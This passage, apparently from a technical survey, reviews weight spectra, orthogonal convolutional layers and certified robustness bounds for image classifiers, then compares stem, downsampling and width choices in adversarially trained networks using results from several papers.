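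C is the number of channels in the network's input, and the figure for typical inputs is based on the assumption that there are no more channels than positions. For an input with 64 channels of 56 × 56 positions, the three orders are 1/8, 1/64 and 1/448 of the input's norm, ignoring constants.

The older theorem is more informative at this size once constants are included. For odd activations and a probability of 95%, it gives a perturbation of about a fifth of the input's norm when the input resembles random noise. The guarantee is weaker for inputs whose channels vary together, as features of photographs do.

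### What survives training

The output of an untrained network is meaningless, so reversing its sign isn't a mistake in the usual sense. The theorems matter in practice only to the extent that trained networks keep the properties of random ones.

In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) went a little beyond initialization with a theoretical study of very wide networks whose weights stay close to their initial values during training. Such networks can learn a task well, yet a single gradient step still finds adversarial perturbations. In practical networks, the weights usually move further from their initial values.

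In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues followed a related quantity through training. To first order, changing each pixel by up to ε can raise the training loss by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. They proved that, for random weights, this sum grows as √D for a wide class of architectures, including stacks of strided convolutions. Doubling the side of an image quadruples D, so it would double the effect that a given change per pixel can have on the loss. This agrees with the theorem of Daniely and Mehalel, in which a step of constant length, spread over D numbers, changes each by about 1/√D.

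In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the growth with √D persisted after both ordinary training and adversarial training with projected gradient descent, but weakened and eventually disappeared as they regularised the networks more strongly. They also found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, and suggest that networks may revert to gradients like those at initialization away from the training data. If so, the random case describes gradients on the inputs an attacker cares about better than behaviour on the training set would suggest.

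Training preserves the spread of gains within a layer less consistently. Each training step adds a sum of simple patterns to the weight matrix, and each pattern responds to one mixture of features. Whether a pattern raises the matrix's operator norm (its largest gain) depends on the pattern's strength. A classical result gives the threshold for a large square random matrix with gains between 0 and 2, when the pattern is independent of the random weights. A pattern with gain θ leaves the largest gain at 2 if θ ≤ 1 and raises it to θ + 1/θ if θ > 1. For example, a pattern with gain 3 raises the largest gain to 3.33, well above the rest. The input direction with this gain largely matches the mixture of features the pattern responds to, so the layer becomes most sensitive to changes that resemble that mixture.

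The patterns that training adds do depend on the initial weights, because the network uses those weights to compute them. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, 2026) extended the theory to this case and compared it with measurements. They trained residual convolutional networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 steps and examined a layer in the first block. Most gains still followed the Marchenko–Pastur law, but a few large ones separated from the rest. The results were similar for 256 and 2,048 channels.

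Training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet changed the whole distribution of gains in the measured layer, which had 256 channels. Most gains shrank, while a tail of large ones grew beyond the random limit. Lauditi and colleagues attribute the difference to the network having 1,000 outputs, one for each class, instead of ten. A simplified linear model with many outputs shows a similar change after one training step. The two experiments also used different optimisers and datasets, so the number of classes may not be the only cause. The ImageNet network trained for only one pass through the data, and longer training could change the gains further.

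Lauditi and colleagues made these measurements on a kM × kC matrix of each layer's weights, not on the layer matrix or the patch matrix. This is one of the four arrangements in Singla and Feizi's bound. A large gain in this matrix raises its upper bound on the layer's operator norm, but the norm itself may rise less. Similarly, a direction with a small gain in this matrix need not correspond to any image that produces little or no output from the layer.

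Other measurements also show a partly random spectrum. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) reports that after training, most gains still follow a modified Marchenko–Pastur law, but some are larger than those of random matrices. The modified law has an extra free parameter, so it fits more easily than the original. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) likewise treats a trained matrix as random noise plus a simpler signal, but presents this as a modelling device, not a claim about the whole network.

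First layers can differ much more from the random case. The largest gain of a random 64 × 147 patch matrix, the shape in ResNet-50's stem, would be about five times the smallest. In the trained stem, the ratio is roughly 48 million. The median gain is about 95% of the mean in a random square matrix, but about 8% in ViT-B's square patch embedding. There is no general theory yet of how the gains change during training. Luo and colleagues describe how a network's Lipschitz constant evolves during training as an open problem, and the recent framework they discuss tracks an upper bound on it.

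## Orthogonal convolutions: layers built to amplify no direction

Training alone tends to leave a layer with very unequal gains. An engineer can instead make the layer orthogonal, which means that every gain equals 1 except those that the layer's shape sets to zero. An orthogonal layer never amplifies a change in its input, and a network built from such layers has a small, known Lipschitz constant, so its predictions can come with a proof of robustness.

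### Rows, columns and patches

Achour and colleagues define orthogonality according to the shape of the layer matrix A, which has MN² rows and CS²N² columns. If M ≤ CS², the rows of A must have length 1 and be at right angles to one another (AAᵀ = I). The layer then removes the part of an input that lies in the null space of A and preserves the length of the rest. If M ≥ CS², the columns must meet the same condition (AᵀA = I), and the layer preserves the length of every input.

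Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of A. A row-orthogonal layer therefore preserves the length of every gradient but may lose some changes in the input. A column-orthogonal layer preserves every change in the input but may shrink gradients. An orthogonal layer avoids both problems only when A is square, meaning M = CS².

A layer with an orthogonal patch matrix isn't necessarily orthogonal. The matrix's rows are the filters at a single position, so its orthogonality puts different filters at right angles there but doesn't require filters at neighbouring positions to be at right angles to each other. On the four-pixel ring, the filter (1, 1)/√2 has length 1, but two neighbouring copies of it share a pixel and have an inner product of 1/2. This is why the layer's gains were √2, 1, 1 and 0. An orthogonal layer can also have a patch matrix that isn't orthogonal. With the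 filters (1, 1)/2 and (1, −1)/2 at stride 1, the layer has four gains of 1 on the ring, although both gains of its patch matrix are 1/√2. The two conditions are equivalent when the filter is as wide as the stride, because the windows then cover every pixel once.

### Which shapes allow orthogonality

With wrap-around padding, Achour and colleagues proved exactly when suitable weights exist:

- if M ≤ CS², they exist when M ≤ Ck² and not otherwise;
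- if M ≥ CS², they exist when S ≤ k and not otherwise.

In the impossible cases, the layer matrix cannot have a high enough rank for orthogonality. Each output position depends on at most Ck² input numbers, so the rank is at most Ck²N². Orthogonal rows require a rank of MN², and orthogonal columns require a rank of CS²N².

When an orthogonal layer is possible, the proof constructs one that only copies input numbers. Each filter has a single weight of 1, which picks out one channel at one pixel of its window. If the filters pick different channels or different pixels within one S × S tile, no two outputs copy the same input number, so the rows are at right angles. When M ≥ CS², the first CS² filters copy every input number exactly once, and the remaining filters are zero. Such a layer only rearranges pixels, so the theorem guarantees that an orthogonal layer exists, but not that there are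 enough different ones to learn from.

Applied to layers of ResNet-50, and treating their padding as wrap-around, the conditions give the following results.

| Layer | C → M | CS² | Ck² | Orthogonal layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 stem, stride 2 | 3 → 64 | 12 | 147 | columns |
| 1 × 1 bottleneck entry | 256 → 64 | 256 | 256 | rows |
| 3 × 3 inside the bottleneck | 64 → 64 | 64 | 576 | both |
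| 1 × 1 bottleneck exit | 64 → 256 | 64 | 64 | columns |
| 3 × 3, stride 2 | 128 → 128 | 512 | 1,152 | rows |
| 1 × 1 shortcut, stride 2 | 256 → 512 | 1,024 | 256 | impossible |

The shortcut takes only 256 numbers as input per output position, so at best it has a gain of 1 in 256 directions and 0 in all others. Its operator norm is then 1, so it can still be part of a network with a robustness guarantee, but half of the directions of the gradient at its output vanish during backpropagation. A 2 × 2 filter at the same stride would solve this problem.

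Such exceptions are uncommon. Achour and colleagues listed 49,152 layer shapes with up to 64 channels and filters, strides of 1, 2 and 4, and filters up to 7 × 7. An orthogonal layer exists for 44,924 of them, and in all the others the stride exceeds the filter width.

### Zeros at the border leave almost no choice

Other kinds of padding are much more restrictive. Take a single filter (a, b, c) on a line of pixels with a zero at each end. The first row of the layer matrix contains only b and c, the last contains only a and b, and the rows between contain all three weights. If every row has length 1, then

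b² + c² = 1, a² + b² = 1 and a² + b² + c² = 1

so a and c must be zero. Achour and colleagues used this argument to show that, at stride 1 with zero padding, every filter of an orthogonal layer is zero except at its centre. The layer can mix channels at each pixel but can't combine neighbouring pixels, so it is a 1 × 1 convolution.

Without padding, a stride-1 layer with M ≥ C and filters larger than 1 × 1 can't be orthogonal if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide. In one dimension, the first pixel is multiplied only by the first weight of each filter, the last pixel only by the last weight, and a pixel in the middle by all of them. Each pixel's column in the layer's matrix must have length 1, so the squared first weights must add up to 1, as must the squared last weights and all the squared weights together. This is impossible because the squared first and last weights alone add up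 to 2.

These results rule out only exact orthogonality. A zero-padded layer can still be nearly orthogonal. Robustness guarantees also still hold, because zero padding never raises the operator norm above the peak of the frequency response.

### A penalty for unequal gains

Adding a penalty to the training loss can make layers nearly orthogonal. Two research groups proposed the penalty L_orth in 2020, and Achour and colleagues corrected its form for M > CS². The calculation takes the inner product of every pair of filters, including each filter with itself, at every shift that is a multiple of the stride and leaves the two overlapping. The target is 1 for a filter with its own unshifted copy and 0 otherwise. L_orth is the sum of the squared deviations from these targets. If M > CS², the filters cannot all be independent and some deviation is unavoidable, so M − CS² is subtracted from the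 sum.

For the filter (1, 1)/√2 at stride 1, the inner products of the filter with copies of itself shifted by −1, 0 and 1 are 1/2, 1 and 1/2, so L_orth = 1/4 + 0 + 1/4 = 1/2. At stride 2, the filter overlaps only its unshifted copy, so L_orth is zero.

The penalty takes little computation because it depends only on the filters, not on the image size. Achour and colleagues proved that the squared differences between AAᵀ (or AᵀA in the column case) and the identity matrix add up to exactly N² · L_orth, or N · L_orth in one dimension. On the ring this gives 4 · 1/2 = 2, which matches the squared gains of 2, 1, 1 and 0, whose squared differences from 1 also add up to 2.

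A sum that grows with the image could still hide a few very large gains. A second theorem excludes this. Outside the forced null space, every gain σ satisfies

|σ² − 1| ≤ √(α · L_orth)

where α is (2⌊(k − 1)/S⌋ + 1)² M for M ≤ CS² and (2k − 1)² C for M ≥ CS². With 128 channels, 128 filters of 3 × 3 and stride 2, √α is about 34. If training reduces L_orth to one millionth, all these gains lie between about 0.98 and 1.02 for images of any size. The small excess still matters for a proof, because ten layers with a norm of 1.017 have a product of 1.18.

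Achour and colleagues minimised the penalty alone for each of the 44,924 possible shapes. The resulting layers were almost perfectly orthogonal whenever M ≠ CS². In the square case, where M = CS², only about 14% of runs succeeded. This case includes the 3 × 3 layers inside ResNet-50's bottlenecks. In the failed runs whose gains they plotted, most gains were close to 1 but a few were far from it.

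They leave the cause open. One possibility is that the set of square orthogonal layers is disconnected, with no continuous path between its separate parts. Li, Haque and colleagues showed this for orthogonal convolutions in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019). The simplest case is a single 3 × 3 filter on one channel at stride 1. If it had two or more nonzero weights, two copies could be shifted so that only one pair of nonzero weights overlapped, and their inner product wouldn't be zero. L_orth is therefore zero only when the filter has a single nonzero weight of 1 or −1, which leaves 18 isolated solutions. But the orthogonal matrices of square fully connected layers are disconnected too, and those layers had no such trouble in the experiments of Achour and colleagues.

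In a whole network, the penalty weight controls the trade-off between accuracy and orthogonality. Achour and colleagues trained a network with nine convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with ten steps of projected gradient descent, limiting the change to each image to a Euclidean length of 36/255. With penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.01, the network was more accurate on unchanged images than one with exactly orthogonal layers, and about as robust. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, lowering the weight from 10 to 0.01 clearly raised accuracy on unchanged images without making attacks much more successful. However, a ten-step attack is fairly weak, and Achour and colleagues did not calculate certified accuracy.

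### Exact constructions

An exact construction leaves the optimiser free to choose any parameters and converts them into an orthogonal layer. With wrap-around padding and stride 1, this is possible one frequency at a time, because a layer is orthogonal if its block at every frequency is. Lai, Huang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the block

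W = I − 2V(V\*V)⁻¹V\*

where V is the Fourier transform of freely chosen weights and V\* its conjugate transpose. W reverses the sign of everything in the space that V's columns span and leaves everything at right angles to that space alone, so it can't change any length. V must have fewer columns than rows, since a square V would give W = −I whatever its weights. A single layer of this kind can't represent every orthogonal convolution, but a network can stack several.

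The formula needs no iteration. Two earlier methods approximate an orthogonal layer, SOC with a truncated series and LOT with repeated Newton steps. Lai and colleagues point out that approximation errors can leave a layer with an operator norm above 1, which would undermine any proof that relies on the norm being 1.

Methods that work frequency by frequency generally produce filters as large as the image. Li and colleagues avoid this with the Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization (BCOP), which composes small orthogonal convolutions. A 1 × 2 piece uses a projection matrix P to split the channels at each pixel into two parts at right angles. It leaves one part in place and moves the other by one pixel:

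y_j = Px_j + (I − P)x_{j+1}

With wrap-around padding, each part of each pixel appears exactly once in the output and is added to a part at right angles to it, so the total length stays the same. Two horizontal pieces, two vertical ones and a 1 × 1 orthogonal layer combine into a 3 × 3 filter. The optimiser still can't move between disconnected families of these filters. Li and colleagues got around this by doubling the number of channels, because the largest connected family with 2n channels can represent every BCOP convolution with n channels.

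Convolutions with a stride above 1 are harder to make orthogonal. For stride S and C input channels, most methods sort the pixels into S² grids and build a stride-1 layer on the resulting CS² channels. The time needed to make a matrix orthogonal grows with the cube of the number of channels, so this step takes about S⁶ times as long, or 64 times at stride 2. Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, instead combine a BCOP filter with a second filter whose width equals the stride. The second filter is orthogonal if its patch matrix is. At stride 2, two 2 × 2 filters merge into one 3 × 3 filter.

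The number of channels between the two filters affects whether their combination is orthogonal. If the first filter expands its input and the second reduces it, the combination can fail to be orthogonal even when both filters are, for the same reason that copying windows can make a layer non-orthogonal even when its patch matrix is orthogonal. Boissin and colleagues use max(C, ⌊M/S²⌋) channels, which makes both filters row-orthogonal or both column-orthogonal.

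The method, called AOC, also covers two other common designs. A grouped convolution, in which separate groups of filters see separate groups of channels, is orthogonal exactly when each group is. A transposed convolution, which enlarges its input, uses the transpose of the layer matrix, so orthogonal rows become orthogonal columns.

Building the filters takes the same time however many images are in a batch. In a ResNet-34 with 224 × 224 images, AOC made a training step 75% slower than ordinary convolution with batches of 128, but only 13% slower with batches of 512. The original BCOP code took about twice as long as ordinary convolution even with batches of 512. After training, AOC's filters run as ordinary convolutions. AOC's code is part of Orthogonium, a library of orthogonal and other 1-Lipschitz layers described in *Orthogonium* (2026).

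### From equal gains to a guarantee

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Let f(x) be the list of scores for an image x, t the predicted class, and m the margin between the highest score and the second highest. Suppose a perturbation r makes the score of some other class j at least as high as that of t. The difference f_t − f_j was at least m before the perturbation and is at most 0 after it, so it has fallen by at least m.

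This difference is the inner product of the score list with a vector that has 1 at position t, −1 at position j and zeros elsewhere. The vector has length √2. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, the score list moves by at most L‖r‖, so the difference changes by at most √2 · L‖r‖. The prediction can therefore change only if

‖r‖ ≥ m / (√2 · L)

No smaller perturbation can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses, and checking this takes only one run of the network. Serrurier and colleagues give a guarantee of m/2 for networks in which each score separately has Lipschitz constant 1. The divisor is 2 rather than √2 because two scores can each move by the full length of the perturbation.

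Large gains are harmful here because L is in the formula's denominator. Dividing each layer by its operator norm would also bring L down to 1, but it would shrink directions with small gains even further, and the margin could shrink with them. Orthogonal layers avoid this, provided the activation doesn't discard anything either. Certified networks therefore often replace the ReLU with MaxMin, which takes the channels in pairs and puts the larger value first. MaxMin only reorders the values, so it preserves the vector's length. If all layers are also row-orthogonal, the gradient of every score has length 1 almost everywhere. The product of the operator norms, which is a loose bound in ordinary networks, is then the exact Lipschitz constant.

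Researchers usually report certified accuracy at a Euclidean length of 36/255, or about 0.14 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With L = 1, a margin of 0.2 guarantees that no change up to this length can alter the predicted class. The guarantee covers only very faint changes. A change of this length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each number by about 0.65 of a brightness step on the 0-to-255 scale. Robustness tests commonly allow attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel, which can be twelve times as long.

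### Certified accuracies

Lai and colleagues built a network called BRONet from their layers. The table compares it with earlier networks by the percentage of test images each classified correctly and the percentage for which each was also provably robust. Cayley Large has orthogonal layers. AOL Large has only roughly orthogonal layers, with norms of at most 1. LiResNet limits operator norms with a penalty.

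| Dataset | Network | No attack | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley Large | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| | AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| | LiResNet | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| | BRONet, synthetic images added | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
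| | BRONet, synthetic images added | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 47.3% | 35.3% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| | BRONet | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
| | BRONet, synthetic images added | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |

Exact orthogonality explains little of BRONet's lead. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the same network design and trained each version on CIFAR-10 with synthetic images. At 36/255, their own layers reached 78.3%, SOC 78.2%, and ordinary convolutions with a penalty on the operator norm 78.1%. The lowest result, 76.4%, came from LOT, which used so much memory that the network had room for only two LOT layers instead of twelve. On ImageNet, orthogonal layers added half a point at 36/255, and the rest of the improvement came from a new loss and a different pooling step. Limiting the largest gain seems to matter much more than making all the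 gains equal, at least in networks of this depth.

### Do equal gains cost accuracy?

BRONet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 81.6%, far below the roughly 95% of an ordinary small residual network. An obvious possible cause is that orthogonal layers apply the same gain to every direction. ViT-B's first layer shrinks half of its directions to less than a twentieth of their original size, presumably because they carry little useful information. An orthogonal layer of the same shape would have to pass them all at full strength.

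Lai and colleagues argue theoretically that networks with a small Lipschitz constant L have limited capacity. They measure capacity by how well a class of networks can fit random labels, and this measure is at most proportional to L. They then prove that if capacity is low, the share of training images without a large margin can't be much smaller than the network's error rate on new images. Such a network can't give every training image a large margin if it makes mistakes on new ones, so their loss gives less weight to images that already have a large margin. The theorem takes the error rate as given, so it explains why some margins stay small but not why accuracy is low. It also applies to any network with a small L, whether or not its gains are equal.

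A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself prevent accurate predictions. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 also divides its Lipschitz constant by 1,000 but leaves every prediction unchanged. Accuracy is also compatible with robustness if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two images from different classes are more than 2ε apart. For two classes A and B, let an image's score be its distance to the nearest member of B minus its distance to the nearest member of A, divided by two. This score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and it is above ε on all of A and below −ε on all of B. It therefore classifies every image correctly with a guarantee of at least ε. For a guarantee of 36/255, 2ε is only 0.28, and photographs of different objects usually differ by much more. The hard part is learning such a function from a limited number of examples, as a real network must.

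The results of Boissin and colleagues suggest that the loss function causes much of the drop in accuracy. They trained pairs of similar AOC networks, with the loss set for accuracy in one network and for robustness in the other.

| Dataset | Aim | No attack | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| | robustness | 74.0% | 64.3% |
| | robustness, with extra data | 85.3% | 75.0% |
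| ImageNet | accuracy | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| | robustness | 42.1% | 26.3% |

The ImageNet comparison is cleaner because both networks have 53.1 million weights, whereas the robust CIFAR-10 network is about eighteen times as large as the accurate one. On both datasets, orthogonal layers allowed accuracy fairly close to that of ordinary networks when the loss did not require large margins. The 0.0% means that no correct prediction had a margin large enough for the proof, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 gives no useful guarantee when margins are tiny. An attack could still fail on some images.

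A single factor in the loss can control this balance. Achour and colleagues multiplied the scores of their orthogonal networks by 20 before computing the cross-entropy loss, because a network whose scores can change only slowly may otherwise fail to learn. The larger the factor, the smaller the margin needed for a low loss. Serrurier and colleagues designed a different loss for such networks, which rewards a large average difference between the scores of the two classes and penalises individual images whose margin is too small. Without this penalty, the classifier made many mistakes even on two crescents of points that are easy to separate. They report robustness guarantees without a significant drop in accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of photographs of faces.

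More data also reduces the loss of accuracy. Adding four million synthetic images to CIFAR-10 raised BRONet's ordinary accuracy by 5.6 points and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by 7.7. Boissin and colleagues argue that robust training needs far more data and larger networks than ordinary training. Even with the extra images, BRONet is about eight points less accurate than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. It is unclear how much of that gap is due to equal gains, since LiResNet, whose gains need not be equal, reached nearly the same accuracy with the same images.

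## Stem, downsampling and width in adversarially trained networks

Orthogonal layers make a network robust by limiting its gains. Adversarial training, the more common method, leaves the layers free and teaches the network with attacked images. For each training image x with label y, an attack searches for the change δ, of size at most ε, that raises the loss L most. The optimiser then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the changed image:

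min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so training approximates it with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), often one to three. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

Most comparisons of robust architectures use adversarially trained networks because ordinary training leaves little to compare. Under a strong attack that changes each pixel by at most 1/255, ordinarily trained ImageNet networks classify about 1% of images correctly or fewer, with or without a blur before subsampling. After adversarial training, a ResNet-50 reaches about 35% at 4/255, so the benefit of a better design can be measured. However, *NERO-Net* (2026) notes that adversarial training makes the architecture's contribution hard to separate from that of the training. These figures also depend on the attack used,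 unlike certified accuracy.

### The stem of ResNet-50

The 7 × 7 convolution and the max-pooling in ResNet-50's stem each halve the resolution. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) changed one feature of this stem at a time. They trained every version on ImageNet with one-step attacks and tested it on the full validation set with ten-step PGD attacks that changed each pixel by at most 4/255. All versions have about 26 million weights.

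| Stem | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| original: 7 × 7 at stride 2, max-pooling, 64 filters | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| second reduction postponed to the first residual block | 57.08% | 33.08% |
| 4 × 4 at stride 4 (separate patches) | 55.40% | 31.68% |
| 4 × 4 at stride 3 | 55.75% | 32.41% |
| 4 × 4 at stride 2 | 56.58% | 32.83% |
| 4 × 4 at stride 1 | 56.72% | 33.20% |
| 2 × 2 at stride 2 (separate patches) | 56.38% | 31.91% |
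| original with 32 filters | 55.89% | 29.73% |
| original with 96 filters | 57.29% | 32.06% |

Peng and colleagues trained the original network three times, and its accuracy under attack had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, so most of these differences are probably not due to chance. They conclude that a convolutional stem works better than a patch stem because it has a smaller stride and overlapping windows.

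The evidence that overlap between windows improves robustness is weak. In the 4 × 4 series, every reduction in stride also increases the overlap, so the series can't separate their effects. The original stem's windows overlap heavily, but it did worse under attack than separate 4 × 4 patches, possibly because of its max-pooling. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, come closer to isolating overlap. In ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network whose stem uses separate 4 × 4 patches, they widened the filters to 7 × 7, kept the stride at 4 and added an activation. Robust accuracy rose only from 46.5% to 46.6%.

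Resolution seems the better explanation. A smaller stride or later downsampling gives the next layers larger feature maps, but it also takes more computation, and Peng and colleagues held only the number of weights fixed. In Singh and colleagues' comparison table, a small network from RobArch, an earlier design by Peng's group, has about as many weights as ResNet-50 but uses roughly 50% more computation.

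Peng and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with 32 filters to the smaller number of weights, but by my count of the affected layers, the difference is only about 15,000 weights out of 26 million. The size of the output may matter more. After max-pooling, 32 channels of 56 × 56 contain 100,352 numbers, while the image contains 150,528, so near any one image, at least a third of the directions in which the input can change have no effect on the stem's output. A stem with 64 filters needn't lose any directions, so this doesn't explain why accuracy improves further with 96. At 8/255, however, accuracy was higher with 32 filters (13.25%) than with 64 (12.62%).

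The stem also matters less when combined with other changes. Peng and colleagues redesigned ResNet-50 step by step and raised its accuracy under PGD from 30.59% to 39.65%. Postponing downsampling and widening the stem to 96 filters contributed 1.03 of these 9.06 points. Redistributing width and depth contributed 3.28 points, and replacing ReLU with a smooth activation contributed 3.22.

### Patches or small convolutions

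Singh and colleagues compared stems in three networks: ConvNeXt-T; ViT-S, a small ViT with 16 × 16 patches; and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which cuts the image into the same patches as ViT-S but processes them with convolutions. They replaced each patch stem with a series of 3 × 3 convolutions at stride 2, each followed by normalisation and a smooth activation. They used two convolutions in ConvNeXt-T and four in the other networks. The change added at most 0.7 million weights to networks with 22 to 29 million, and increased computation by at most about 9%.

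They trained the networks against two-step attacks that changed each pixel by up to 4/255, and tested them with AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet images. "Basic" training started from random weights and lasted 50 epochs. "Full" training started from a network trained without attacks, lasted 300 epochs and used heavy data augmentation, such as mixing images. Each cell gives the accuracy with the patch stem, then with the convolutional stem.

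| Network | Training | No attack | 4/255 per pixel | Euclidean length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | basic | 64.0 → 64.2% | 37.1 → 37.6% | 28.9 → 40.2% |
| | full | 72.4 → 72.7% | 48.6 → 49.5% | 38.0 → 48.4% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | basic | 60.5 → 62.1% | 31.7 → 33.5% | 20.8 → 40.0% |
| | full | 69.0 → 70.2% | 44.2 → 45.9% | 36.6 → 49.2% |
| ViT-S | basic | 61.5 → 62.8% | 31.8 → 34.4% | 35.5 → 39.2% |
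| | full | 69.2 → 72.5% | 44.0 → 48.1% | 37.5 → 50.4% |

Against the attack used in training, the new stem raised accuracy by 2.6 to 4.1 points in ViT-S and by less than one point in ConvNeXt-T. It made almost no difference in a larger ConvNeXt with 89 million weights, trained for 50 epochs (54.34% and 54.38%), while a ViT of similar size still gained 2.6 points. Replacing ViT's 16 × 16 patches seems to matter more than replacing ConvNeXt's 4 × 4 patches.

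The last column is more surprising, because the networks never saw such attacks in training. Changing every number in a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 6. A change of length 2 is smaller overall, but an attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels. Singh and colleagues leave open why the convolutional stem helps so much here. Filter size played a part in ConvNeXt-T, where accuracy under this attack was 38.8% with a first layer of 7 × 7 filters at stride 2, 44.2% with 5 × 5 filters and 47.8% with 3 × 3 filters. Once the stem had ordinary pretraining, though, the 5 × 5 and 3 × 3 versions performed about equally well.

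For full training, Singh and colleagues had no pretrained weights for the convolutional stems, so they attached new stems to pretrained networks and trained these networks normally for 50 to 100 more epochs. The resulting networks were still 0.5 to 1.1 points less accurate than the originals before adversarial training began, so a better starting point doesn't explain the convolutional stems' advantage.

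The size of the null space doesn't explain it either. In ViT-S, the convolutional stem outputs as many numbers per patch as the patch embedding does, so near any one image it must also lose at least half the input directions. But its activations allow it to lose different directions for different images, while a patch embedding always loses the same ones.

### Early or late reduction

Because the stem in ViT-S replaces 16 × 16 patches, Singh and colleagues could also vary where in the stem the resolution falls, and they tried five convolutional stems. In the table, "48/2" means a layer with 48 filters at stride 2. The second column gives the smallest number of values that any layer of the stem outputs per 16 × 16 patch. I calculated it from these settings.

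| Stem | Narrowest layer | No attack | 4/255 per pixel | Euclidean length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384/16 (patch embedding) | 384 | 65.1% | 39.2% | 37.4% |
| 48/2, 96/2, 192/2, 384/2 | 384 | 68.0% | 43.3% | 46.3% |
| 48/2, 48/2, 48/2, 384/2 | 192 | 64.8% | 41.1% | 45.3% |
| 48/4, 384/4 | 384 | 64.5% | 40.3% | 46.2% |
| 48/4, 96/2, 192/2, 384/1 | 192 | 64.7% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| 48/4, 96/4, 192/1, 384/1 | 96 | 64.6% | 39.3% | 45.8% |

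Singh and colleagues conclude that earlier reduction lowers robustness to per-pixel attacks. The second, fifth and sixth rows, which have the same numbers of filters, support this. Their robust accuracy falls from 43.3% to 40.4% and 39.3% as the reduction happens earlier. But with fixed numbers of filters, reducing the resolution earlier also leaves fewer values in the middle of the stem. The third row keeps the gradual reduction but narrows the stem by using fewer filters, and this alone lowers robust accuracy by 2.2 points. Early reduction might therefore do less harm if more filters made up for the lost positions. Narrowness doesn't explain all of the differences, since the stem with two layers at stride 4 is no narrower than the best one and still scores 3 points lower, though it also has fewer layers.

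All five convolutional stems did about equally well against attacks of Euclidean length 2, so ViT-S's robustness to these attacks doesn't depend much on where the downsampling happens.

Enlarging the test images also gives a network more resolution, but it should help an attacker with a per-pixel limit too. Even so, when Singh and colleagues tested a large ConvNeXt, trained at 224 × 224, on 256 × 256 images, its robust accuracy against attacks of 4/255 rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. Against attacks of 8/255, enlarging the images to 320 × 320 lowered its accuracy from 30.4% to 27.9%.

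### More filters everywhere

Early work on adversarial training found that wide networks did best, and many researchers took this to mean that more filters make a network more robust. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) separates the two conditions an image must meet to count towards robust accuracy. The network must classify the image correctly, and no permitted change to the image may alter the prediction. The paper uses the term "perturbation stability" for the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not the prediction is correct.

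The experiments used 34-layer wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any change in the output under attack, multiplied by a factor λ. At width 10, each residual block has ten times as many filters as at width 1. The attack is 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| λ | Width | No attack | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
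| 6 | 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 6 | 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 6 | 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 18 | 1 | 70.13% | 74.63% | 47.02% |
| 18 | 5 | 79.97% | 73.77% | 55.43% |
| 18 | 10 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

For a given λ, wider networks were more accurate but less stable. At λ = 6, the usual setting, these effects cancelled out between widths 5 and 10. Raising λ restored some stability, and the widest network then performed best. The best λ was 9 at width 1, 12 at width 5 and 18 at width 10. Researchers had often tuned λ on a small network and reused it for a large one, which put the large one at a disadvantage.

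Wider networks were also more robust on ImageNet, though depth may be a better use of the same weights. Peng and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and a version with twice as many filters in its 3 × 3 layers. Under PGD at 4/255, ResNet-50 reached 30.43% accuracy with 26 million weights, and the wider version reached 34.10% with 69 million. ResNet-152, which is deeper but no wider than ResNet-50, reached 35.85% with 60 million. Redistributing ResNet-50's weights over more layers with fewer filters produced the 3.28-point gain mentioned above.

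### Fewer filters in the last stage

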